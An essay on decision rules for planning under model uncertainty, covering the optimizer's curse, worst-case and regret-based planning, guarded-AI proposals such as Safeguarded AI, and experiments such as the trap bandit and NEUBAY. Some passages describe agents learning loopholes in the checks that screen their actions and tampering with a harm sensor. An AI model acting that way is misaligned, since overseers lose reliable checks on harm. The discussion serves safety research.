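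Suppose a used car is worth 10 to you if it is sound and 2 if it isn't, half of all such cars are sound, and the price is 5. If the owner is moving abroad and has to sell whatever its condition, the car is worth 6 to you on average and you should buy it. But if the owner knows the car's condition and would keep a sound one rather than sell it for 5, only unsound cars are for sale at that price, and you should expect a car worth 2. A maxmin buyer who allows every probability of soundness refuses to buy from either owner. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who thinks typical investors are too bold when the other side knows more than they do and too timid when the other side is equally ignorant.

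A planner that searches its own world model picks the plan to which the model assigns the highest value, and one possible reason for a high value is an error in the plan's favour. Al-Najjar and Weinstein remark that the mere offer of a gamble tends to be bad news. The fact that a plan won a search over a million candidates could be bad news too, even though nobody chose the model's errors to rig the odds against the planner.

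A defender of the maxmin rule can turn this into an argument with four premises:

1. Search favours plans whose value the model overstates.
2. The error in the chosen plan's value is therefore more like an opponent's move than like chance.
3. Against an opponent who can pick any model in a set, the maxmin rule is the right rule.
4. The set contains a model close enough to the truth.

If all four hold, a planner should choose by the worst case even though nobody is working against it. The argument doesn't depend on whether Ellsberg's choices are rational for people.

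### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described how search favours overrated plans in 2006 and called the effect the optimizer's curse. Suppose that a planner's estimates are unbiased, so that for any particular plan they are right on average. The estimate for whichever plan looks best is still too high on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of plan $i$ and $\hat v_i$ its estimate. If $c$ is the plan the planner chooses and $b$ is the plan that is really best, then

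$$\hat v_c - v_c \;\ge\; \hat v_c - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b.$$

The first inequality holds because no plan is really better than $b$, and the second because no plan has a higher estimate than $c$. The right-hand side is the error for one fixed plan. That error averages zero, so the error for the chosen plan averages zero or more.

The overestimate grows with the number of plans. If every plan is really worth 0 and the estimates have independent standard normal errors, the highest estimate averages about 1.5 with 10 plans, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. The overestimate is smaller when the plans' true values are further apart, because the best plan is then more likely to have the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007) revised their figures for this effect in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, but the pattern did not change. The overestimate is also smaller when plans share an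 error. Suppose two equally good plans each look 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal chances. The higher estimate is 0.5 too high on average if the errors are independent, but right on average if they always match.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who co-wrote a 2007 paper on the same problem, points out that an overestimate doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision. If all 100 plans are worth 0, picking the one that looks best does no harm. The harm comes from using the inflated estimate to decide something else. The post discusses decision trees, in which someone who believes the estimates and takes the best-looking option at each later choice will overvalue the whole tree. A planner that works backwards from later choices can make this mistake at every step, and it will tend to prefer branches that lead to many poorly understood options.

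### A familiar plan among unfamiliar ones

The planner now also has a familiar plan, which it knows is worth 1. The unfamiliar plans are all still worth 0, so the familiar plan is always the right choice. The table shows how often three planners wrongly choose an unfamiliar one. The naive planner uses its estimates unchanged. The Bayesian planner halves the estimate for each unfamiliar plan, and the cautious planner subtracts three standard deviations from it.

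| Unfamiliar plans | Average estimate of the best | Naive | Bayesian | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 82% | 21% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 2.5 | Nearly 100% | 90% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 96% |

The Bayesian planner has the right method but the wrong prior. If its prior for the value of an unfamiliar plan is normal with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, and its estimates have error variance $\sigma^2$, the plan's expected value given the estimate is

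$$E[v_i \mid \hat v_i] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,\hat v_i.$$

Halving is correct if both variances are 1. But in this example the true values don't vary at all, so $\tau^2$ should be 0. The planner would then value every unfamiliar plan at 0 and always take the familiar one. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of Bayesian correction, but Ben-Haim asks where the distributions are supposed to come from.

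The cautious planner follows the maxmin rule. If its set allows each plan's true value to be up to three standard deviations from the estimate, whatever the values of the other plans, the lowest value of a plan is its estimate minus 3. The best of 100 unfamiliar plans then has a lowest value of about −0.5 on average, and the planner takes the familiar plan.

However, the last row shows that any fixed margin fails if the planner searches enough plans. The true value of any one plan has a 99.7% chance of being within three standard deviations of its estimate, but among 100,000 plans about 270 will be outside that range. The planner also has to know the size of the errors to set the margin. If it thinks their standard deviation is 0.5 when it is 1, it subtracts only 1.5, and with 100 unfamiliar plans it makes the wrong choice 46% of the time.

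The example also makes caution look better than it is, because none of the unfamiliar plans is any good. Suppose instead there is just one unfamiliar plan and it is really worth 3. The cautious planner turns it down 84% of the time, and the Bayesian planner only 16%.

A worst-case margin does not change the planner's choice if every plan is equally uncertain. Without the familiar plan, subtracting 3 from each of the 100 estimates, or halving them, leaves the same plan on top. The margin can only move the planner from less certain plans to more certain ones, so it is useful only if the planner can tell which plans are more certain.

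Ben-Haim proposes a related method, called info-gap analysis, that doesn't fix the margin in advance. The planner states the lowest value $q$ it would accept, then picks the plan that would still reach $q$ under the largest errors. If plan $i$ has an error scale of $s_i$, this is the plan with the highest $(\hat v_i - q)/s_i$. Suppose one plan has an estimate of 5 and an error scale of 2, while a safer one has an estimate of 3 and an error scale of 0.5. If the planner requires 2, the scores are 1.5 and 2, so it picks the safer plan. If it requires 2.8, the scores are 1.1 and 0.4, so it picks the first plan. The designer has to choose this requirement instead of the size of the set, and the choice can matter just as much.

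### Right and wrong priors

A Bayesian with the correct prior is immune to the optimizer's curse. It values each plan at its expected value given the data, and its choice depends only on the data, so

$$E[v_c \mid \text{data}] = \max_i E[v_i \mid \text{data}].$$

Suppose a planner has a correct prior and calculates each plan's expected value exactly. Averaged over the prior, the plan it chooses is then worth exactly what it expected, however many plans it searched. Search therefore favours overrated plans only when the planner's estimates differ from those expected values.

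The case for maxmin planning thus rests on misspecification. This is a significant concession, because a critic can reply that the planner needs a better prior rather than a different decision rule. But a better prior may not be available if, as Aryal and colleagues expect, all of the agent's hypotheses are false. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, notes that in this case, with independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy. These are the theories that best predict the kind of data the agent has seen.

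Those theories may be wrong about a plan that nobody has tried. Suppose a robot slips on 30% of its ordinary steps and is considering a jump whose true value is −5. Its two models are both slightly wrong about slipping.

| Model | Slip rate | Value of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.28 | 10 |
| Second | 0.35 | −5 |

The robot gives the models equal weight at first. After 300 slips in 1,000 steps, it favours the first by about 105 to 1, because that model's slip rate of 0.28 is closer to the observed 0.30 than the second model's 0.35. It now values the jump at about 9.9. A maxmin robot that keeps both models values the jump at −5 and stays put, only because it hasn't discarded the second model, which predicts slips less well. A maxmin robot that dropped any model at least 100 times less likely than the best would jump.

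*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of the risks of planning with learned models, warns that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety, and the example fits that warning. The problem is probably worse for agents that learn mostly from simulated experience. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that learn complex behaviour entirely inside a world model, where no real outcome can correct an overrated plan.

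### Is search like an opponent?

Even with a wrong prior, the errors a search finds differ from an opponent's moves. If the planner picks one of the 100 unfamiliar plans at random, its estimate for that plan is right on average, so the curse disappears. But an opponent who could choose the error after seeing the pick would do as much damage to a random choice as to any other.

An opponent would also use the largest error the set allows, whereas a search finds only the largest favourable error among the plans it considers. In the example with standard normal errors, the right deduction from the best plan's estimate is about 1.5 after a search over 10 plans and 3.2 after a search over 1,000. The cautious planner deducts 3 in both cases, which is too much for 10 plans and slightly too little for 1,000. A planner that adjusted its deduction for the number of plans it had considered could do better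 than one that imagined an opponent.

A model's errors also don't react to caution the way a chess opponent might respond to a defense on one side of the board by attacking the other. But caution does change which plans the search favors. A planner that ranks plans by their lowest value over a set looks for plans where that value is high, so it will tend to find plans where that value is overestimated.

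The analogy is closest when a system has learned to get past a check. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* lists among its open problems how to ensure that an agent that proposes actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the estimator that screens them. If training rewards the agent for proposals that pass, the agent can adapt to the estimator's errors much as an opponent would. The premise then seems close to literally true, but only for the relation between the agent and the check, not for search in general.

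The maxmin rule suits a planner facing an opponent whose aims are directly opposed to its own. Most real opponents want something else. The owner of the used car, for example, wants a good price and doesn't care whether the buyer loses. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a planner should base the amount of manipulation it expects on the other side's incentives, not on a taste for caution. But the planner may not know those incentives. If its set covers everything the opponent could do, the maxmin value is still a guaranteed minimum, whatever the opponent wants.

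### Errors that every model shares

All of this protection depends on which models are in the set. Suppose a robot has three models, all learned from data collected in summer, and is choosing between two routes in winter.

| Route | First model | Second model | Third model | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the bridge | 9 | 8 | 9 | −10 |
| Through the tunnel | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The bridge is icy, but none of the models accounts for ice. The bridge's lowest value across the models is 8 and the tunnel's is 5, so the maxmin robot takes the bridge. The rule protects a planner from errors on which its models disagree, but not from errors they all share. A longer search is more likely to find a plan that every model overvalues.

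The set doesn't have to contain the exact truth. If every plan is really worth at least its lowest value in the set minus some amount $\delta$, the chosen plan is worth at least the maxmin value minus $\delta$. But the condition has to hold for the plans the search might choose, which may be very unlike the ones in the data, so a model that is accurate for typical plans isn't enough.

Researchers hope to measure how far a model is from the truth. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models that software can analyse formally, and cites earlier work on learning models with a measurable abstraction error, roughly the accuracy lost by simplifying the environment. The paper treats such results as evidence that agents could detect and correct their own deviations from a specification. A bound on the error would support the fourth premise,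 but only if it held for behaviour the agent hadn't tried yet.

The argument is weaker than its four premises suggest, but it still has some force. It works best when designers know roughly what kind of error to expect, such as a misjudged grip on ice, and can include that error in the set, but can't say how likely it is. It gives the least support for using a set to guard against errors they haven't thought of.

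### Checking a plan against every model

Some proposals for safe AI apply the worst case to a safety requirement instead of to the whole value of a plan. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes systems with a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification according to the model. The world model can be a single model, a set of models or a distribution over them, and should if possible err on the side of treating too many outcomes as possible.

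The proposal uses sets most explicitly for human behaviour, which is probably too complex for a model that is both accurate and easy to interpret. Designers could instead assign each person a set of possible behaviours and have the verifier check that the specification holds for every one. A delivery robot might be allowed to cross a pavement only if the chance of a collision is below one in a million whether a pedestrian stops, walks on or turns back.

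This requirement differs from the maxmin rule because a system can rank the plans that pass by some other standard. In the boat example, sailing was worth 146 or 74 depending on the surveyor, and staying home was worth 100. If a plan must be worth at least 50 under both models, both plans pass. The agent can then compare their averages, which are 110 for sailing and 100 for staying home, and sail. Someone still has to choose what counts as acceptable.

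The proposal also requires a specification that a system can satisfy completely, to relieve the pressure to optimise. This can limit the optimizer's curse. In the earlier example of worthless plans with standard normal errors, a planner that accepts the first plan with an estimate above 1 overrates it by about 1.5 on average, whether the list has a hundred plans or a million. A planner that picks the plan with the highest estimate overrates it more as the list gets longer.

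*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* considers the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough, and replies that a guarantee can take the model's unreliability into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a guarantee that covers $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this is 0.90 for 100 steps but only 0.37 for 1,000. The bound on $\epsilon$ also has to apply to the steps the system actually takes, and a search may favour steps where the model is wrong.

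Another reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. That seems right, but people may not be able to audit an accurate model inside a neural network. The proposal's last reply is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and writing down a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the model down, but its assumptions may still be false.

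### Cautious bounds on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* describes a guardrail that combines probabilities with a worst case. The guardrail estimates the chance that an action will cause harm and rejects the action if that chance is above a limit.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.90 |

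The average chance of harm is 5.4%, so a guardrail that uses the average allows the action. The cautious guardrail lists the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. Its bound is the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps. With $\alpha = 0.05$ it keeps A, B and C, but not D, because D's probability of 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1. The bound is 30%, so the guardrail rejects the action. With $\alpha = 0.01$ it also keeps D, and the bound rises to 90%.

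If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ this rule never drops the true theory, and the guardrail's bound is never below the true chance of harm. For example, if the true theory had a prior probability of 0.1, an $\alpha$ just below 0.01 would make this probability at least 90%. The result doesn't require the data to be independent. If they are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a simpler rule works once there are enough data. The guardrail then uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and chance of harm, which is C here.

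The guardrail avoids one weakness of a fixed credal set, because a far-fetched theory drops out as evidence against it accumulates. But the true theory still has to be on the list with a prior probability above zero, which is a version of the premise that the set contains a good model. Nobody knows that probability, so nobody can be sure that $\alpha$ is small enough. A very small $\alpha$ also lets in some theories that fit the data but predict harm from harmless actions, and in the paper's experiments the guardrail then rejected almost everything.

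One of the paper's examples shows what considering the worst case can add to averaging. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when a sensor records harm. While the sensor works, both theories fit the data equally well, so more data can't show which is right. If tampering with the sensor would hide harm, an agent that trusted the wrong theory could treat tampering as safe. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories for as long as the sensor works. If the theory about real harm also predicts harm from tampering, the guardrail can reject the first attempt. Among these proposals, this is the strongest case for worst-case choice, because designers can foresee the error, an agent might exploit it, and the data can't correct it.

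### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, a British research funding agency, has backed a programme on such guarantees with £59 million. The programme's original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would model the consequences of an autonomous agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits. Dalrymple wanted the probability of unsafe behaviour to stay below a threshold for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. This requirement considers the worst case across the family but uses ordinary probabilities within each member.

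The programme has since changed direction. ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon by default (ARIA, 2025). Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, reports in *Safeguarded AI*, a second version of the plan (May 2026), that £18 million moved from machine learning to software tools for modelling and verification. Ammann also considers a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA cancelled a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes and turned to cybersecurity first.

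Planning with sets of models remains one of the programme's research aims. Ammann still wants a modelling framework that handles both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and describes moving from probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models as one way to widen what people can verify. She also wants monitors that check new observations against the model while a system is running. These could reveal an error that none of the models in the set accounts for, though possibly only after the system had begun to act on it.

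Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, but the fourth premise is also easiest to satisfy there. Engineers can describe the behavior of a program far more completely than that of pedestrians or energy markets. A verified operating system would therefore be weak evidence that a set of models can contain the truth about a plan that involves people.

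## Experiments with worst-case, average-case and regret-based agents

Researchers have recently tested agents that plan by the worst case, the average case or regret. Which rule does well depends largely on how dangerous the test world is and what the agents know about the danger.

### A bandit with a trap

Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent for simple repeated choices and compared it with Bayesian agents. In their main test, a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms of a slot machine. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may also be risky, in which case the better-paying arm occasionally loses the agent 1,000.

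The infra-Bayesian agent has probabilities for which arm gives more reward, but none for whether the world is risky, so it takes the worst case over the two kinds of world. The Bayesian agents also have a prior probability that the world is risky. The greedy Bayesian agents always choose the arm with the higher expected reward. Regret is measured against an agent that knows which world it is in.

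| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

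The regret figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trap has a 1% chance of a catastrophe that subtracts 1,000 from the reward. The trap's expected reward is 0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.3 per pull and the other arm's is 0.3, so each pull of the trap adds 9.6 to the expected regret. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 9.6 corresponds to one pull, and the misinformed Bayesian's 609.6 to about 64. The misinformed Bayesian keeps pulling until a catastrophe happens, because only a catastrophe can convince it that the world is risky. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 63%, close to the 65% in the table.

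In the mostly safe worlds, a regret of 39.6 means choosing the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100. The infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm gives the higher reward and then avoids it, because that arm would be the trap in a risky world. This is a lot of regret to accept for safety when only 1% of worlds are risky. Even an agent that pulled the trap in every round of every risky world would add only 0.01 × 960 = 9.6 to its average regret.

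The Bayesian with the right prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in the mostly risky worlds, so the advantage there came entirely from the other Bayesian's wrong prior. That prior also had to be very wrong, because a greedy Bayesian that gives risky worlds probability $\alpha$ values the better-paying arm at $0.7 - 10\alpha$, which is more than 0.3 only if $\alpha$ is below 0.04. An agent that started at 50%, or even at 10%, would have been cautious too. Choosing actions more randomly didn't help the misinformed agent much. When it sampled a world from its beliefs each round and acted as if that world were real, its catastrophe rate was 64.5%.

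The infra-Bayesian agent had no comparable handicap, because its set always included the right kind of world. If its designers had left out risky worlds, it would have pulled the trap as confidently as the misinformed Bayesian, and no hypothesis in its set could have explained the first catastrophe. Aryal and colleagues didn't test that version, so their experiment shows the benefit of being able to include a danger without estimating its probability, but not that worst-case agents cope better with dangers their designers missed.

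Their other bandit doesn't distinguish between the rules. The first arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process resets both probabilities each round. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesians that were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of these picked the first arm. But they acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would pick the second. An agent that had to pick one arm by minimax regret would too, since the second arm can fall short of the other by at most 0.3 per round and the first by up to 0.5.

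A third experiment uses Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box behind. The agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy. However, it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy exactly, so it faced no ambiguity to be cautious about.

### Averaging over learned models

The researchers gave the bandit agents their hypotheses, but an agent in offline reinforcement learning has to learn its models from a fixed record of past behaviour, and can't try anything out until training is over. Most methods for this problem are conservative. They penalise actions that the record doesn't cover, or let the agent simulate only a few steps ahead. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) interpret these methods as strict or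 softened versions of the maxmin rule, applied to all the models that fit the data. Their method, NEUBAY, instead maximises the average return over models.

Ni and colleagues introduce the idea with a two-armed bandit. The data contain only pulls of the first arm, which pays half the time. They trained a collection of models on these data, and the models' predictions differed about ten times as much for the second arm as for the first. An agent that penalizes this disagreement heavily enough always picks the first arm. The averaging agent tries the second arm for a while and then commits to whichever looks better.

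Suppose an agent tries the second arm for the first ten of 100 rounds, then picks the better arm for the rest. If the second arm pays 90% of the time, the agent earns 90 on average, compared with 50 for the conservative agent. If the second arm pays only 10% of the time, the agent earns 1 from the trials and 45 from the first arm, for a total of 46. It therefore risks losing 4 for a chance to gain 40. This works because a bad pull loses so little, whereas a single pull in the trap bandit could lose 1,000.

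For harder problems, NEUBAY trains 100 neural networks to predict what happens next and treats them as equally likely. It picks one network at random to generate each whole imagined trajectory, and trains a policy with memory on many such trajectories so the policy can learn from early experience which kind of world it is in.

The policy tends to choose actions whose value the agent overestimates, which is the optimizer's curse at work. Ni and colleagues found that imagining further ahead reduces this problem. If a trajectory stops after $H$ steps, the agent estimates the value of the starting action as

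$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j r_j + \gamma^H Q,$$

where the $r_j$ are the imagined rewards and $Q$ is its estimate of everything after the last step. $Q$ is usually the less reliable part. With a discount factor of 0.99, it has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and less than 0.01 after 512. The cost is that errors in the predicted states build up along a long trajectory.

NEUBAY therefore stops a trajectory when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. On most tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, the longest quarter of trajectories reached at least 64 to 512 steps. The cut-off is a form of caution, even though NEUBAY doesn't penalize uncertainty, because it keeps the policy from training on long imagined trajectories through situations that none of the networks can predict well. Ni and colleagues avoided looser cut-offs, so we can't tell from their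 results how well averaging works without one. Tighter cut-offs performed much worse. On one group of tasks, the average score fell from 80 to 23 when trajectories stopped at the 90th percentile of disagreement, because the agent then relied too much on $Q$.

The full test used 33 datasets from simulated robots that run, handle objects or cross mazes. NEUBAY had the best average score on seven of them, three by a statistically significant margin. It averaged lower than the best conservative method with a learned model on all four groups of tasks.

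| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method with a learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and walking (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Running and walking (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Handling objects (Adroit) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Crossing mazes (AntMaze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

Which approach did better depended on the data. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets that recorded poor behaviour and 5 of the 7 that recorded decent behaviour in a fair variety of situations, but on only 3 of the 15 that recorded decent behaviour in a narrow range of situations. This makes sense, because an agent that stays close to the recorded behaviour will do reasonably well only if that behaviour is decent. Ni and colleagues suspect that their networks also represent uncertainty badly when the data are narrow.

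NEUBAY differs from other methods in many ways besides averaging, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. A cleaner test added a penalty for disagreement to NEUBAY and changed nothing else. On the first group of tasks, a moderate penalty made almost no difference to the average score (80.4 instead of 80.1), but the heaviest reduced it to 57.4. The effect varied widely between datasets. A penalty raised the score for one hopping robot from 54 to 106, but even the smallest penalty cut the average on four of the maze tasks from 43 to 5. The test somewhat favours averaging, because the other settings were those that had worked best without a penalty.

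Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each dataset by checking how well the finished policy did in the true environment. This is common in the field, and the competing methods benefited too. But if a setting let the policy exploit errors in the models, the researchers could see the poor result and choose another. That check isn't available to a planner whose first real trial could be a disaster. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing back penalties where safety is critical.

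*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) also samples models from a distribution, but shifts probability towards those that give the policy a lower value. This resembles the smooth model of ambiguity aversion, which likewise gives unfavourable models more influence without depending on the worst one alone.

### Training on the mazes with the most regret

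Regret has a different use in training. An agent may learn the wrong goal if the right and wrong goals lead to the same behaviour in nearly all its training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives the example of a mouse rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, the mouse may learn to go to the corner and ignore the cheese.

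Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of the training mazes, and the highest possible return is 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average can therefore produce this mouse, which will fail if the cheese is usually elsewhere after training. Its regret in a single maze with the cheese far from the corner may be close to 1, so training that minimises the largest regret would not produce it.

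Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that minimax regret training avoids the problem if it works as intended. The mouse can see the whole maze, so some policy is optimal in every maze and has no regret in any of them. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible maximum regret must then satisfy

$$\max_{\theta} \left[ V^*(\theta) - V(\pi, \theta) \right] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\theta$ is a maze, $V^*(\theta)$ is the best return possible in it and $V(\pi, \theta)$ is the policy's return. The policy is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the best in every maze, and so in any mixture of mazes it might meet later.

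A planner that doesn't know which model is true usually has no policy that is best under all of them. The mouse does have a policy that is best in every maze, and exactly maximizing average return would also find it, as long as every maze had some weight. The theorem therefore describes what happens when training is imperfect, as it always is. It doesn't show which rule to use when the models require different plans.

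The maxmin rule doesn't offer the same protection. Suppose walls surround the cheese in one maze. Every policy gets 0 there, so every policy has the same worst case, and by the maxmin rule the mouse that goes to the corner is as good as any other. The mouse's regret in that maze is also 0, so a regret-minimising trainer would look for mazes where the mouse could have done better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirm that worst-case training can fail in this way when some mazes offer little reward to any policy.

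They ran experiments in three kinds of maze:

- In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner.
- In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the mouse may learn to look for the dish.
- In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Keys are usually scarce, so it may learn to collect more than it needs.

Across the experiments, the share of training mazes that revealed the difference between the goals ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The baseline was domain randomization, which draws training mazes at random from a fixed distribution. The regret-based methods used an adversary, a program that looks for mazes with high regret and makes the agent train on them more often. One kind of adversary could only reuse mazes it had already drawn, while another, ACCEL, could also edit them.

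Agents trained with domain randomization pursued the wrong goal unless about 10% of mazes were revealing in the first and third environments, or about 1% in the second. In the first environment, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of mazes were revealing, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL did best when a separate program calculated the highest possible return in each maze. Agents trained this way pursued the right goal in all three environments, even when only 1 maze in 100,000 was revealing.

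Designers usually can't calculate the highest possible return, so the more realistic version of ACCEL used the highest return the agent had achieved in each maze. In the environment with keys and chests, this version did worse than domain randomization. An agent that wastes its time on keys may never achieve a high return in a maze that would reveal this mistake. Its record and current score are then both low, so its estimated regret is close to zero. Because this approximate benchmark is too low, the adversary ignores the mazes the agent needs to train on.

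Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, also found that existing regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels. Their new estimate did better, especially in larger environments when combined with a new way of generating levels. This improves the weakest part of the method, although the researchers aimed to help agents cope with unfamiliar levels, not to stop them from learning the wrong goal.

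Minimax regret training also needs a correct reward in the rare mazes that distinguish the goals. If the designers had accidentally rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner in those mazes too, the adversary would have found nothing to correct. The adversary must also be able to reach such mazes. When none of the training mazes distinguished the goals, ACCEL still prevented the problem if its edits could create some that did.

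### Regret and averaging with the same models

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, come closer to comparing decision rules for a planner. They gave several planners the same list of possible models for each of 13 problems. One planner searched for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Another averaged the models into one and found the best policy for it. The table shows the maximum regret of each planner's policy on four of the problems.

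| Problem | Average model | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Power management | 5.92 | 5.92 |
| Machine maintenance (smallest version) | 580 | 555 |
| Disaster rescue (smaller version) | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Taxi | 35.4 | 12.5 |

The average model matched the regret planner on two of the 13 problems and came within 10% on five more, but on the taxi problem its largest regret was almost three times as high. The regret planner has an advantage because Lutz and colleagues score the planners by the quantity it minimises. A score based on average reward could favour the average model. Merging the models is only a rough substitute for averaging a policy's value over them. The comparison doesn't include a maxmin planner.

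They are mainly interested in preparing several policies and choosing one after learning which model is true. Going from one policy to two gave the largest reduction in regret, and eliminated it in two of their six types of problem. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar approach for an agent that must find out by trial and error which policy works best.

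One example is a machine part that slips by an unknown amount $p$ between 0 and 1. If the designers calibrate it for a slip of $c$, it succeeds with probability $1 - (p - c)^2$. The best single calibration is 1/2 under either maxmin or minimax regret, and its largest regret is 1/4. With three calibrations, at 0, 1/2 and 1, the slip is never more than 1/4 from the nearest one, so the largest regret is 1/16.

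In Engelen and colleagues' simulated data centre, the largest regret found fell from 14.3 with one policy to 3.9 with two. But choosing between policies takes time. With ten policies, the best one had been identified in only about half the runs after 10,000 trials, although the recommended policy was by then nearly as good. These results suggest that much of the performance lost to caution comes from committing to one policy for every possible world. Having several policies helps when the unknown quantity stays fixed and the agent can experiment safely, which it couldn't do in the trap bandit.

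### Who chose the models, and how hard the planner searched

| Experiment | Who chose the priors or sets | Was the truth in the set? | Could the planner exploit model errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap bandit | Researchers, including the wrong prior | Yes | Barely, with only two arms |
| NEUBAY | Learned from data, with settings tuned in the true environment | Probably not exactly | Yes |
| Cheese, keys and chests | Researchers chose the mazes and how many were revealing | Yes | No, the agent trained in the mazes themselves |
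| Average model and minimax regret | Researchers listed the models | Yes | It searched hard, but one model was exact |

Only NEUBAY's experiments combined a strong optimiser with learned models whose errors were unplanned, so they are the most relevant to model exploitation. They give some support to both sides. Averaging was competitive, so strict pessimism isn't always necessary. But averaging needed a limit on where the agent could trust its models, and conservative methods did better when the data covered few situations. The scores are averages over episodes, so a policy that occasionally caused a disaster could still score well.

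The trap bandit has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It measures catastrophes directly, but its two arms give the planner almost nothing to search. With thousands of arms, and models that wrongly rated a few of the dangerous ones as safe, the experiment would have tested whether worst-case choice still helps when the planner's search can find the models' errors.

None of these experiments tests worst-case, averaging and regret-minimising planners with the same deliberately wrong models. A fair test would train one collection of models on data that lack some hazard, such as ice, and give it to all three planners. Researchers could then gradually lengthen the search and measure how the chosen plans did in the real environment, including how often they led to disaster. They would also need to vary how many of the models happened to predict the hazard.

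Letting the planners learn during the test might not solve the problem. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses agents that keep updating their beliefs over a list of wrong models. Their average regret falls to zero in the long run only if they settle on a model whose optimal action happens to be the right one. Otherwise, without further assumptions about how the models are wrong, their average regret isn't guaranteed to fall at all.
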